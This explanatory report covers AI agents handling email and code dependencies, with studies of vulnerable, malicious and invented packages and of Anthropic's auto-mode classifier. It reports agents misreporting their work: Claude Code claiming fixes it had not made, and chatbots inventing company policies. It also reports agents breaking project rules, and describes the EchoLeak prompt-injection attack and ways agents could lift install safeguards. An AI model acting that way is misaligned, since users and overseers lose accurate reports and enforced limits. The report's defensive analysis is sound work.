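An agent can also commit its principal to something. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy, on another page of the same site, ruled this out. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

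The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal did not hold that every statement by a chatbot is a binding contract, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Still, a recipient has even less reason to doubt an email from an employee's own address than a chatbot's statement, so a company would probably find the email harder to disown.

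The loss can be much larger than one refund. In April 2025 an AI support agent at Cursor, a maker of programming software, told customers by email that a subscription covered only one device. Michael Truell, a co-founder, wrote on Reddit that no such policy existed, but some customers had already announced they were cancelling.

Microsoft tells Cowork's users that they are responsible for what it does on their behalf. But the recipient sees the user's name and cannot tell whether the user read the message. Autopilot, a Microsoft agent in early access that follows up on email without a prompt, has its own identity. TecnoAndroid's *Copilot Workspaces e Autopilot, l’agente che lavora senza prompt* (2026) reports that each Autopilot agent also has a named person responsible for it, and that logs record its actions under the agent's name. The company can therefore find out later which person or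 agent made a promise.

### Instructions hidden in incoming mail

A language model receives its user's request and the text of an incoming email as one sequence of words, and it has no fully reliable way to determine which to follow. A sender can therefore put instructions for the agent in an email, sometimes hidden from human readers. Microsoft warns that hidden instructions may deceive Copilot and advises users to stop a task if something unexpected happens.

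In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let a single incoming email make the assistant leak internal data without a click from the user. Microsoft had already repaired it. An email agent with ordinary permissions has all three parts of what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" behind such attacks: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out.

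An agent cannot be used to steal data if it lacks any one of three abilities: reading mail from strangers, reading private mail and sending messages. Sending is the easiest to restrict, because an agent that cannot read mail from strangers is of little use for sorting an inbox, and one that cannot read private mail can hardly answer any. Even then, a planted instruction can distort a ranking or summary, or change a draft that the user approves without reading closely.

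### Which steps need a limit

An agent can rank mail without asking for approval, since confirming the position of each message would take the user as long as reading the mail. The user does need a complete list in date order that opens with one click, and a short list of senders whose messages always appear at the top. Archiving and marking as read need tighter limits, because they remove the signs that a message is waiting. An agent could do both freely with newsletters and receipts but leave mail from individual people alone, although this would make the inbox longer.

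The sensible default is for the agent to draft replies and leave the user to check and send them. Suppose a user answers 30 emails a day and spends two minutes writing each reply, or an hour in total. If checking a draft takes 20 seconds, drafts reduce the hour to ten minutes, saving five-sixths of the time that fully automatic sending would save. This assumes that the user reads every draft properly, which becomes less likely as they work through all 30.

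Letting the agent send replies only to known recipients is less burdensome. Software outside the model can compare each address with those the user has written to before and save any reply to a new address as a draft. If five of the 30 replies go to new addresses, checking them takes less than two minutes a day. The inconvenience falls mainly on new contacts, who wait longer for an answer. The restriction would stop most attempts to send data to an outsider, but not a message that tells a colleague about the user's medical appointment.

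Forwarded threads and attachments should therefore need a person's approval, whoever the recipient is. Software can recognise both, but it cannot reliably recognise a promise. An agent that writes for a company could send fixed texts by itself, such as an acknowledgement of receipt, and leave anything about prices, refunds, deadlines or blame as a draft. Many customers would then wait until the next morning for an answer that the agent could have sent within seconds.

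## Coding agents choosing libraries and versions

A user who asks a coding agent to add a login page or a spreadsheet export rarely says which outside software the new code should use. The agent chooses, and its choice can remain in the product for years.

### Packages, versions and known flaws

For common tasks, such as reading a spreadsheet or encrypting a file, programmers use code that other people have published instead of writing their own. A unit of this code is called a package or library, and a package that a program needs in order to run is called a dependency. Anyone can download packages from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Each project lists its dependencies in a text file called the manifest. A tool called a package manager reads the manifest and downloads the packages.

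Every release of a package has a version number, usually in three parts, such as 2.4.1. By convention, the third part goes up for bug fixes, the second for new features that leave existing programs working, and the first for changes that may break them. A change in the first part is called a major upgrade. A manifest can specify one exact version or a range.

Packages have dependencies of their own, known as transitive dependencies, so a manifest with ten entries can bring in hundreds of packages that nobody on the project chose. Public databases list security flaws, or vulnerabilities, found in packages, along with the affected versions. The security company Snyk sells a scanner that checks projects against such lists. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vulnerable package was in the manifest in only 35% of the scanner's findings for npm and 14% for Maven,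 a package manager for Java, and that the rest were in transitive dependencies.

An agent that needs a new function first decides whether to write the code itself or use an existing package. If it uses a package, it has to choose one and then choose a version. Later, when a new release comes out or someone finds a flaw, an agent or a person has to decide whether to update. Software can check whether a version has a known vulnerability, but a company can't decide whether to write its own login system by looking up the answer in a database.

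### How often agents pick a vulnerable version

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, Purdue University, 2026) compared agents with people on 117,062 dependency changes in 2,807 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The changes came from pull requests, which are proposed edits that maintainers can accept or reject. For each package that a pull request added or updated, the researchers checked whether the chosen version had a vulnerability that was already public.

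| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Picks with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of those that need a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that removed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect on vulnerable dependencies | 98 more | 1,316 fewer |

Agents made about eight more vulnerable picks per 1,000 than people did. Their mistakes also took more work to fix, since a major upgrade can require changes to the program's own code. Most of these mistakes were avoidable, because a patched version already existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable picks. However, 23% of the vulnerabilities people introduced were critical, the highest severity grade, compared with 12% for agents.

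These small rates add up in a new project. If each pick independently has a probability p of being vulnerable, the chance of at least one vulnerable pick among 30 new dependencies is 1 − (1 − p)³⁰, or about 53% at the agents' rate and 39% at the people's rate. However, an agent that relies on the same outdated knowledge for every package probably makes its mistakes in clusters, so fewer projects would have a vulnerable pick, but those projects would have more of them.

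Singla and colleagues did not know whether the agents and people had similar tasks, and their figures suggest they did not. People's pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes each, while agents' averaged fewer than two. A person updating old packages will remove many more vulnerabilities than an agent adding a feature, which could explain much of the difference in net effect and perhaps some of the difference in how often each chose vulnerable versions. The agents are also old by now. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the dataset ends on 1 August 2025 and that about two-thirds of its agent pull requests came from OpenAI's Codex.

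*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026), from King's College London, used the same dataset and found new dependencies in only 345 of 26,760 agent pull requests, or 1.3%. That makes dependency decisions look much rarer than the Purdue figures do, but Twist and Zhang counted pull requests, so one that starts a project and adds 40 packages counts once. The Purdue figures count every change to a manifest, including removals and new versions of packages the project already had. Twist and Zhang also covered only four languages and left out lock files, which record the exact version of every package, including transitive ones.

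These differences may not explain the whole gap. Twist and Zhang found 2,128 new dependencies, while the Purdue percentages work out to about 24,000 additions by agents. Twist and Zhang searched for dependencies with text patterns, which they acknowledge can miss cases. They found additions in only 9 of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, which is surprisingly few for languages whose programmers rely on many small packages, so the true rate is probably higher than 1.3%.

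### Why models choose old versions

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, tested ten models on PinTrace, a set of 1,000 Python questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. When asked to write a version number beside each package in the code, the models included at least one version with a known vulnerability in 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks, depending on the model. When asked for a separate manifest instead, they did so in 21.8% to 44.3% of tasks.

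The models tended to choose versions that were already old when their training data ended, with a median release date 9 to 31 months earlier. Older versions appear in far more tutorials and manifests than recent ones, so a model that writes from memory tends to reproduce them. When models specified a version of requests, a popular package for fetching web pages, they chose 2.31.0 three-quarters of the time. If a commonly chosen version has a flaw, models from different companies can put it into thousands of unrelated projects.

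The percentages overstate the risk in ordinary use because Wang and colleagues included only packages with at least one recorded vulnerability. They also filled in the latest release wherever a model gave no version. GPT-5.4 gave versions for only 6% of packages when it wrote manifests, yet 28% of its tasks counted as vulnerable, so the latest release must sometimes have had a known vulnerability. The models also answered a single prompt, whereas an agent can look versions up.

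The researchers also tried two remedies. Telling the models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities reduced the share of affected tasks by at most 2.2 percentage points, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. When the researchers took safe version numbers from a database and put them in the prompt, the shares fell to between 10.9% and 27.6%. Most of the vulnerabilities were public before the models' training data ended, so the models may well have seen reports of them. But it is much harder for a model to recall which versions of a package each report covers than to look them up in a database.

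### Newer agents and an enforced version check

*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested two current agents on 60 tasks, three times each. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs that used the expected package. OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did so in 39%.

Whether the agents chose outdated versions depended heavily on the tools available. Neither agent chose an outdated version from npm or PyPI, where they mostly used package manager commands that fetch the latest release. Both chose outdated versions in all 30 of their runs with GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs on a project's code and has no such command. There, the agents typed version numbers from memory, such as version 4 of a component that had reached version 7.

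An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable, so these percentages can't be compared with Purdue's 2.46%. Some outdated choices were correct. In one task, both agents usually chose an old release of the programming language Kotlin because the project had to run on an old version of Java.

YUL is a program that compares each version with the registry before the agent's edit is written to disk. If the version is outdated or the package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the edit and shows the agent what to change. This enforced limit led to the latest release in 93% of the runs where Opus had first chosen an outdated version and in 96% of such runs with DeepSeek. In two of the remaining runs, DeepSeek rejected the correction, treating the unfamiliar version number as possibly planted.

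An easier option is to write "use the latest version" in the project's instructions, but agents often break such rules. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) found that agents violated 43.1% of the written project rules that applied to their work. Even when the prompt told agents where to find the rules, they searched for them in only 28.9% of runs. The rules mostly covered documentation, style and tests, so agents might follow a security rule more reliably.

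Always taking the latest release can break a working program, and it would also let in a malicious release that an attacker published an hour earlier. A check for known vulnerabilities is less strict, since it lets an agent keep an older version that has none.

### Whether to update

Snyk's scanner knows of a fixed version for 94% of the vulnerabilities it finds, but users have resolved only about 10% of them. One reason is that an update can break the program. Pasiunaite and colleagues built a test of 307 upgrades in 43 real projects. An upgrade passed only if the vulnerability was gone, the program still built, and every test that had passed before still passed. The three agents all used Claude Sonnet 5.5:

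| Method | Upgrades that passed |
|---|---|
| Install the version Snyk recommends and change nothing else | 46.9% |
| Claude Code alone | 59.6% |
| Claude Code with Snyk's scan results | 77.5% |
| Snyk's own agent | 90.2% |

Most of the researchers work at Snyk, which has a stake in the results in the last two rows. Still, the gain from scan results is consistent with PinTrace, where outside information also helped much more than a warning did.

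The failures matter more for deciding who should review updates. Working alone, Claude Code failed 124 upgrades. The vulnerability remained in 107 of them, and in 70 of those Claude Code said it had fixed the problem. A user who read only its report would have missed the mistake, but a second scan would have found it in seconds. With scan results, Claude Code passed 61% of major upgrades and 88% of smaller ones.

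Passing tests is weaker evidence that a major upgrade works, because old tests may not cover what has changed. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) collected 203 upgrades that required edits to the program's own code and graded agents with hidden tests. The best combination of agent and model completed 49.3% of the upgrades. Luo and colleagues also mention an automated upgrade at Spotify that passed the company's checks but failed after release and affected users.

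### Build or borrow

The research firm Amplifying has surveyed what agents choose when nobody names a tool. In the first edition, *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent Claude Code 2,430 requests such as "add user authentication" in four small new projects. About 12% of the identifiable choices were custom code. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, repeated the requests with newer models. The custom share rose from 11% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 20.5% with Opus 4.8 and 21.4% with Fable 5. For authentication (checking who a user is), it was 52% with Sonnet 4.5, 42% with Opus 4.6 and 64% with Fable 5.

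Custom code is often a sensible choice. When asked to add caching (storing results temporarily to avoid recomputing them), Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis, a separate program that someone has to run and maintain. Fable 5 instead wrote a short module, which added no dependency and so no vulnerable version, and noted that Redis could replace it if the application grew.

But custom code can also hide flaws, because public databases don't list vulnerabilities in code that exists in only one project, and no outside maintainer will find and repair them. A company that judged its agents by the number of known vulnerabilities would see an improvement whenever an agent replaced a package with its own code, even if that code was worse. Agents can also duplicate their own code. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) found that agents' reuse of their own earlier code fell from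 83.9% to 69.1% over successive requests. A flaw in a duplicated function must then be repaired in every copy.

Fable 5 sometimes built a login system for a poor reason. In one case it said that the hosted service Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create", so it wrote the login code itself. Many users would rather spend five minutes creating an account. Asking would have let them decide, but in the first edition Claude Code asked a clarifying question, instead of choosing, in only 136 of the 2,430 responses.

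Amplifying sells private benchmarks to companies that make developer tools, so it gains if those companies believe that agents' choices decide their sales. This is a reason for caution about its commercial conclusions, though not necessarily about its counts. The samples are small. The 64% for authentication, for example, is 28 custom choices out of 44. The projects were also new and almost empty, whereas an agent working in an established project would often find a login system already there.

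### Which package

The agent a team uses can also determine which supplier it gets. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, sent identical requests to Codex and Claude Code. Codex chose Statsig, an OpenAI-owned service for switching product features on and off, in 27% of the relevant responses. Statsig was never Claude Code's first choice. Claude Code chose Bun, an Anthropic-owned program for running JavaScript, in 63% of responses, and Codex chose it in 13%, though this comparison had only 30 responses per agent.

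Ong points out that this doesn't prove deliberate steering, since differences in training data or documentation could produce the same pattern. The user has a problem either way, because an agent may favour its developer's products without saying so. A company can avoid this by choosing its own preferred suppliers and giving the agent the list.

### What a check can settle and what needs a person

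A vulnerability check on every pull request should be standard. At the Purdue rate, a check would flag about 25 of every 1,000 packages that agents add or update. About 21 of those would already have a patched version, which the agent could switch to without asking anyone. A person would have to consider the other three or four. The best time to run the check is when the agent first adds a package, because little code depends on it yet and even changing the major version takes little work.

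The check raises false alarms about flaws in functions the program never uses, and it has to run regularly because people keep finding flaws in old versions. It also does little against a package that an attacker has just published.

| Choice | What software can check | What a person should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Whether it exists and has a known vulnerability | What to do if no safe version works |
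| Small update | Whether the flaw is gone and the tests pass | Usually nothing |
| Major upgrade | The same | Whether the tests cover what changed |
| New package | Whether it and its licence are on an approved list | What belongs on the list |
| Login code | Whether certain protections are present | Whether to build it, and whether the result is safe |
| Payment provider | Whether it is the approved one | Which one to approve |
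| Framework | Whether it is the approved one | Which one to build on |

People and software can share decisions about licences. Some open-source licences require anyone who distributes a program containing a package they cover to publish the program's own source code, which could be very costly for a company that sells software. A lawyer can list the acceptable licences once, and software can then check every new package against the list. A package with no stated licence, or an unusual one, goes to a person.

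Login code needs a person's review even if the agent seems good at writing it. In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026), Singh, Mahajan and colleagues had five AI coding assistants build login systems. Ordinary requests produced systems without important protections, such as a limit on password guesses, and so did requests that only added the word "secure". Giving the assistants detailed guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, helped, and asking them to check their code against that guidance helped more. A human reviewer would probably benefit from the same guidance.

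People don't always write safer login code than models do. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) compared models' code with human answers on Stack Overflow. The models' code was far safer at storing passwords, but about the same or worse at handling the cookies that keep a user logged in. The main reason to review login code is the size of the possible loss. One flaw can expose every account, users bear much of the harm, and the company may notice nothing until after an attack.

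Choosing a payment provider is mostly a business decision. Fable 5 chose Stripe in all 21 of its identifiable payment answers. Stripe may be a good default, but the agent has no information about what fees the company could negotiate or where the company plans to sell. For a shop with $2 million in annual sales, a fee difference of half a percentage point comes to $10,000 a year. Someone at the company has to sign the contract anyway, so asking that person to choose the provider adds little delay.

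A framework is the package that gives a program its overall structure, and replacing it can mean rewriting most of the code. It also influences later choices. In Amplifying's July survey, the most common pick changed with the type of project in 13 of 20 categories. All 15 identifiable answers about where to host a Next.js project were Vercel, the company that develops that framework. A user who lets an agent choose the framework may therefore also be letting it choose the hosting company.

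## A malicious package chosen by a coding agent

A vulnerable version of a package contains a mistake that an attacker might exploit, whereas an attacker publishes a malicious package to get into other people's programs. Coding agents choose vulnerable versions somewhat more often than people do, and in at least one known case an agent helped add a malicious package.

*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026), written for the security company ReversingLabs, describes how malware entered openpaw-graveyard, an autonomous cryptocurrency trading program that appears to come from a hackathon. On 28 February 2026, a commit (a recorded change to a project's files) added the package @solana-launchpad/sdk and listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as co-author. The package contained no malicious code itself, but it depended on a malicious one, @validate-sdk/v2, which collected files likely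 to contain passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers. The attackers could then get into users' crypto wallets.

ReversingLabs calls the campaign PromptMink and attributes it to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. The attackers kept the malware out of the bait package so that they could replace the malware without losing the bait's reputation. On 7 October 2025, npm removed an earlier malicious package that the bait depended on. The attackers published the same code as @validate-sdk/v2 that day, then released a new version of the bait that depended on it. ReversingLabs counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months.

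### What is not known about the case

Nobody has shown that the agent chose the package, let alone why. A co-author line shows that the model helped make the commit, but the developer may have asked for the package by name. Pezo's report includes neither the prompt nor a record of the session.

Pezo suspects that the attackers wrote for coding agents, because the README files praised the packages at length. This is plausible because an agent looking for a particular function may have little besides the description to judge a package by. In January 2026, a bot called Zora wrote on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that the same bait package had a function it needed. Zora's post supports Pezo's explanation, but it concerns a different project.

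The report does not name anyone who reviewed the commit. Pezo writes that the trading program ran the malicious code and that leaked credentials gave the attackers access to wallets, but he does not identify a victim or an amount stolen. ReversingLabs sells tools that scan packages, so it benefits from concern about such cases.

### Why installing is riskier than choosing

When an agent chooses a version, it writes a line in the manifest, and a person can change that line before anything runs. Installing a package can run a stranger's code at once. The usual order is as follows:

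1. The agent runs the install command.
2. The package manager downloads the package and may run scripts that come with it, for example to compile part of its code.
3. The agent writes code that uses the package and tests it, which loads the package.
4. A person reviews the finished change.

Malicious code can run at step 2 or 3 with the same access as the agent, which often includes the developer's passwords and keys. Rejecting the change at step 4 protects the program's future users, but those passwords and keys may already have been stolen. A vulnerability check on the pull request also comes too late to prevent this. The PromptMink code apparently ran at step 3 or later, because Pezo describes it as starting when a program loaded or called it and mentions no install script.

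An agent's own warning can also come too late. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) asked agents to set up projects whose files contained a planted problem. They tested nine combinations of model and coding tool, and counted a problem as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing.

| Planted problem | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
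| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 29 or 30 of 30 in every combination |
| Plausible alternative spelling | From 2 to 30 of 30 |
| Package from an untrusted local server | 10 of 10 in one combination, 0 to 3 of 10 in the others |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 30 in every combination |

Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, installed every vulnerable version but named the vulnerability afterwards in 28 of 30 runs. That warning is still useful, because the user can replace the version before anyone exploits it. If a malicious install script has already run, a warning comes too late to prevent the attack, and the user can only try to limit the damage, for example by changing passwords.

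The coding tool mattered as well as the model. Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted local server in all 10 runs with Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 runs in a larger test with GitHub's Copilot CLI. Sonnet 4.6 did better with Copilot CLI when the untrusted server was on the public internet. A company therefore can't judge the risk from the model alone.

Bagmar and Saraf found that a fixed check of names, sources and versions before installation closed most of these gaps, but it would probably have let PromptMink through. The bait package's name was correctly spelled and it came from npm, and a list of vulnerabilities in legitimate packages might not include a malicious one.

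### Packages that do not exist

An agent can also try to install a nonexistent package whose name its model generated. The installation normally fails, but anyone can register an unused name on npm or PyPI for free, and an attacker who registers that name can supply the code that the agent installs.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at USENIX Security in 2025, measured how often models recommend packages that do not exist. The researchers generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and checked the 2.23 million packages that the models recommended. About 19.7% did not exist, with a rate of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

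The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name, ten times each. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never did. An attacker can therefore find out in advance which names are worth registering.

Those models are now old. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and the open model did about as well as the others. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because Churilov took names from the code and install commands, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list the packages they needed. All five newer models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of those names could reach customers of several AI companies.

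These rates are probably too high for current agents. Churilov tested only models that answered from memory, whereas an agent can search the registry or notice that an installation has failed.

People also rarely registered the invented names, taking only 25 of 2,282 within about six months. If models suggest those 25 as often as the other invented names, roughly one package mention in 2,000 would lead to a package registered after a model had invented its name. At least one of the 25 contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

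An invented package name can spread without any further mistake by a model. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced the name react-codeshift to an October 2025 commit that added 47 AI-generated skill files to a public project. A skill file contains written instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. At least two of these files included instructions to run react-codeshift, a name that combines those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. By January 2026 the name was in 237 repositories, nearly all of them copies of the original project or its files.

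Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the name with an empty package before an attacker could, and nobody was harmed. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, mostly by automated scanners, and one to four a day after that. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files, although download counts don't show whether an agent or a person downloaded the package.

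A check that a package exists would have blocked react-codeshift until Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, and allowed it afterwards. Such a check fails when it is most needed, once an attacker has registered the name.

### Approved lists

Software that enforces an approved list blocks every package that nobody has accepted in advance. It would have stopped the PromptMink bait unless someone had added it to the list, and it would stop invented package names whether or not an attacker had registered them.

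However, someone might well have approved the bait package, because its own code was harmless and it did not depend on malware until version 1.0.2. A list of approved packages therefore has to cover indirect dependencies and specific versions to be of much use against this kind of attack.

A list of approved packages is expensive to maintain. Bagmar and Saraf cite research showing that a user who installs an average npm package implicitly trusts 79 others. A bank can pay someone to maintain a list of that size, but a hackathon team will not. The list also fails if an attacker takes over an approved package and publishes a malicious release, unless each new version needs approval too.

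### Waiting periods

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes the package manager ignore any release younger than a set age, which gives others time to find malware in it. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that most package managers for JavaScript and Python now offer one. It cites William Woodruff's analysis of ten attacks, eight of which had a window of opportunity shorter than a week. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* reports that people discovered the malicious versions of Axios, a popular package for web requests, about three hours after release.

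A seven-day wait would not have stopped PromptMink. The malicious package had been on npm for 144 days when the commit added its bait to openpaw-graveyard. If the newest version had been too recent, the package manager would have installed an older one, which was also malicious.

The delay also failed because waiting helps only if someone removes the malware in the meantime, a problem that a longer delay would not fix. Pezo writes that ReversingLabs had listed the package as malicious since its release, yet the attackers were still publishing new versions on npm in March 2026. If ReversingLabs' account of its own list is right, checking a malware list for the package before installing it would have been more useful here.

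The main objection to waiting is that it also delays urgent security fixes. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that teams need patches quickly, and that even a 30-day-old package may be unsafe. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, going a week without the patch could be more dangerous than risking a malicious release.

The reply is to exempt security fixes from the wait. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates, now waits three days before proposing an ordinary update, but GitHub says it still proposes security updates immediately. Hex, the package manager for the language Elixir, lifts the wait when the installed version has a published security warning, so an attacker can't avoid the wait simply by describing a new release as urgent.

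This answers most of the objection, but a fix released before the warning about the flaw would still have to wait, so users need an emergency override. Many package managers provide one as a setting or command option, which an agent can change as easily as a person can. The override has to be outside the agent's control, because otherwise the waiting period is only an instruction that the agent can ignore.

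In *On dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) doubts that Woodruff's figure would hold if everyone waited, since fewer people would run new releases and discover problems. But security companies can scan a release before anyone is harmed by it. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes that registries themselves delay every release for a few days, which would also give maintainers time to notice a release they had not authorised.

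### Install scripts off by default

GitHub explains that attackers like install scripts because they can steal credentials before anyone uses the package. Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, no longer runs dependencies' scripts unless the project allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

This probably wouldn't have stopped openpaw-graveyard even if it had existed in February, because the malware started when a program loaded or called the package. Turning scripts off blocks step 2 but not step 3.

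GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) warns that npm also blocks packages that compile code during installation until someone approves them, so some legitimate packages stop working. When a build fails for this reason, an obvious way for an agent to repair it is to run the approval command. npm records approvals in the project's manifest, which coding agents routinely edit. A company that wants an enforced limit therefore needs a separate check that rejects any new approval made by an agent.

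### Isolated environments without credentials

An agent can work in a container, an environment with no access to the rest of the computer. If the container holds no real passwords or keys, and software cuts off its network access once the packages have been downloaded, malware has nothing valuable to steal and no way to send data out. Unlike a waiting period, isolation works even if nobody ever recognises the package as malicious.

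Isolation would have protected the developer of openpaw-graveyard while the agent wrote and tested the program. It would not have protected people who later ran the program with real wallets, because a trading program needs wallet keys and an internet connection to work. A reviewer still has to find the package before it can do harm, and isolation gives them time to do so.

Isolation takes time to set up, and some tests fail without a network. A developer can often solve this with test accounts. For a trading program, the test account might be a wallet containing $20, which limits the loss even if the isolation fails.

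### Approval for packages new to the project

A person can also approve each package that is new to a project. The approval has to come before the download, because approving only the finished pull request leaves steps 2 and 3 unprotected.

In the PromptMink case, the result of asking a person for approval would have depended on what the request showed. Someone who saw only the bait package's name and README would probably have approved it. A request that also listed the indirect dependencies, with the results of checking them against a malware list, would have given that person a reason to refuse, but only if they read it. The command that ran react-codeshift asks for confirmation before it installs anything, and Eriksen expects most people to press "y", as agents do.

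As a rough guide, a review is worthwhile when the loss it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. Suppose a check takes ten minutes of a programmer's time, worth $10, and catches half of all malicious packages. If a malicious package would cost $100,000, the check is worthwhile when more than one new package in 5,000 is malicious. If it would cost $2,000, more than one in 100 would have to be malicious, and checking every package by hand is hard to justify.

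Many teams can manage this number of requests. Twist and Zhang's counts imply about 80 new packages per 1,000 agent pull requests, which would take about 13 hours to check, although their method probably missed some packages. A company can reduce the checking by letting agents reuse exact package versions, with the same indirect dependencies, that it has already approved for other projects. A new version of a familiar package would still need a check, because malware first entered the PromptMink bait through a new version.

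## Approving a coding agent's actions: people compared with an automatic check

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions prevents harm only if that person notices the harmful ones. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test using Claude Code, its coding agent, in which paid testers stopped 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands and an automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic made that check the default for most subscribers the same month.

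### From approval prompts to auto mode

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's March 2026 launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A shell command is a line of text that tells the operating system to do something, such as list files, run a program or delete a folder. Because the user had to approve or refuse each action, nobody could start a long task and leave it running.

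Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, judges risky actions before they run. It is meant to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, describes which actions reach it:

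| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Reading files, or editing them inside the project | Nobody, with a few exceptions such as protected files |
| Most shell commands, web requests and uses of outside tools | The classifier |
| Anything on the user's "ask" list | The user |
| Anything on the user's "deny" list | Nobody, because Claude Code always blocks it |

By default, the classifier blocks the agent from deploying to a live system, deleting in bulk from cloud storage, irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, or sending sensitive data to outsiders. It lets the agent install packages that the project already lists, so it does not replace a check on new packages. A user can lift some blocks by naming the exact action and its target, but the approval normally covers only that one action.

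When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer route. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, sessions still start with manual approval unless someone chooses otherwise.

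Auto mode is an enforced limit, but a classifier model decides which actions to block, and it can misjudge them. The classifier also applies limits that the user states in the chat, such as "don't push". It rereads these from the conversation at every check, so a limit can be lost if compaction removes the message that stated it, as may have happened to Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

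### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

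The testers refused 143 of the commands and auto mode blocked 937. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them stopped a command, which makes it possible to work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Asking people like these to approve every action in addition to the automatic check would therefore have achieved very little.

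Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change. The decline among testers is called approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people similarly paid less attention to a browser warning the more often they saw it.

Fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the result, however, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may already have had a habit of approving prompts, not understood what the commands would do, or not cared much about a test environment. A company that only reduced the number of prompts might still catch only 17% of dangerous commands, up from 5%.

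The low stakes are the main reason to doubt the 13.6%. People probably take more care with their own company's database than with a vendor's test project. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100% rather than 89%. The commands auto mode was meant to block were also clearly dangerous, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle doubtful ones.

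Anthropic measured its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents run for longer. It reports that, among its business customers, auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests.

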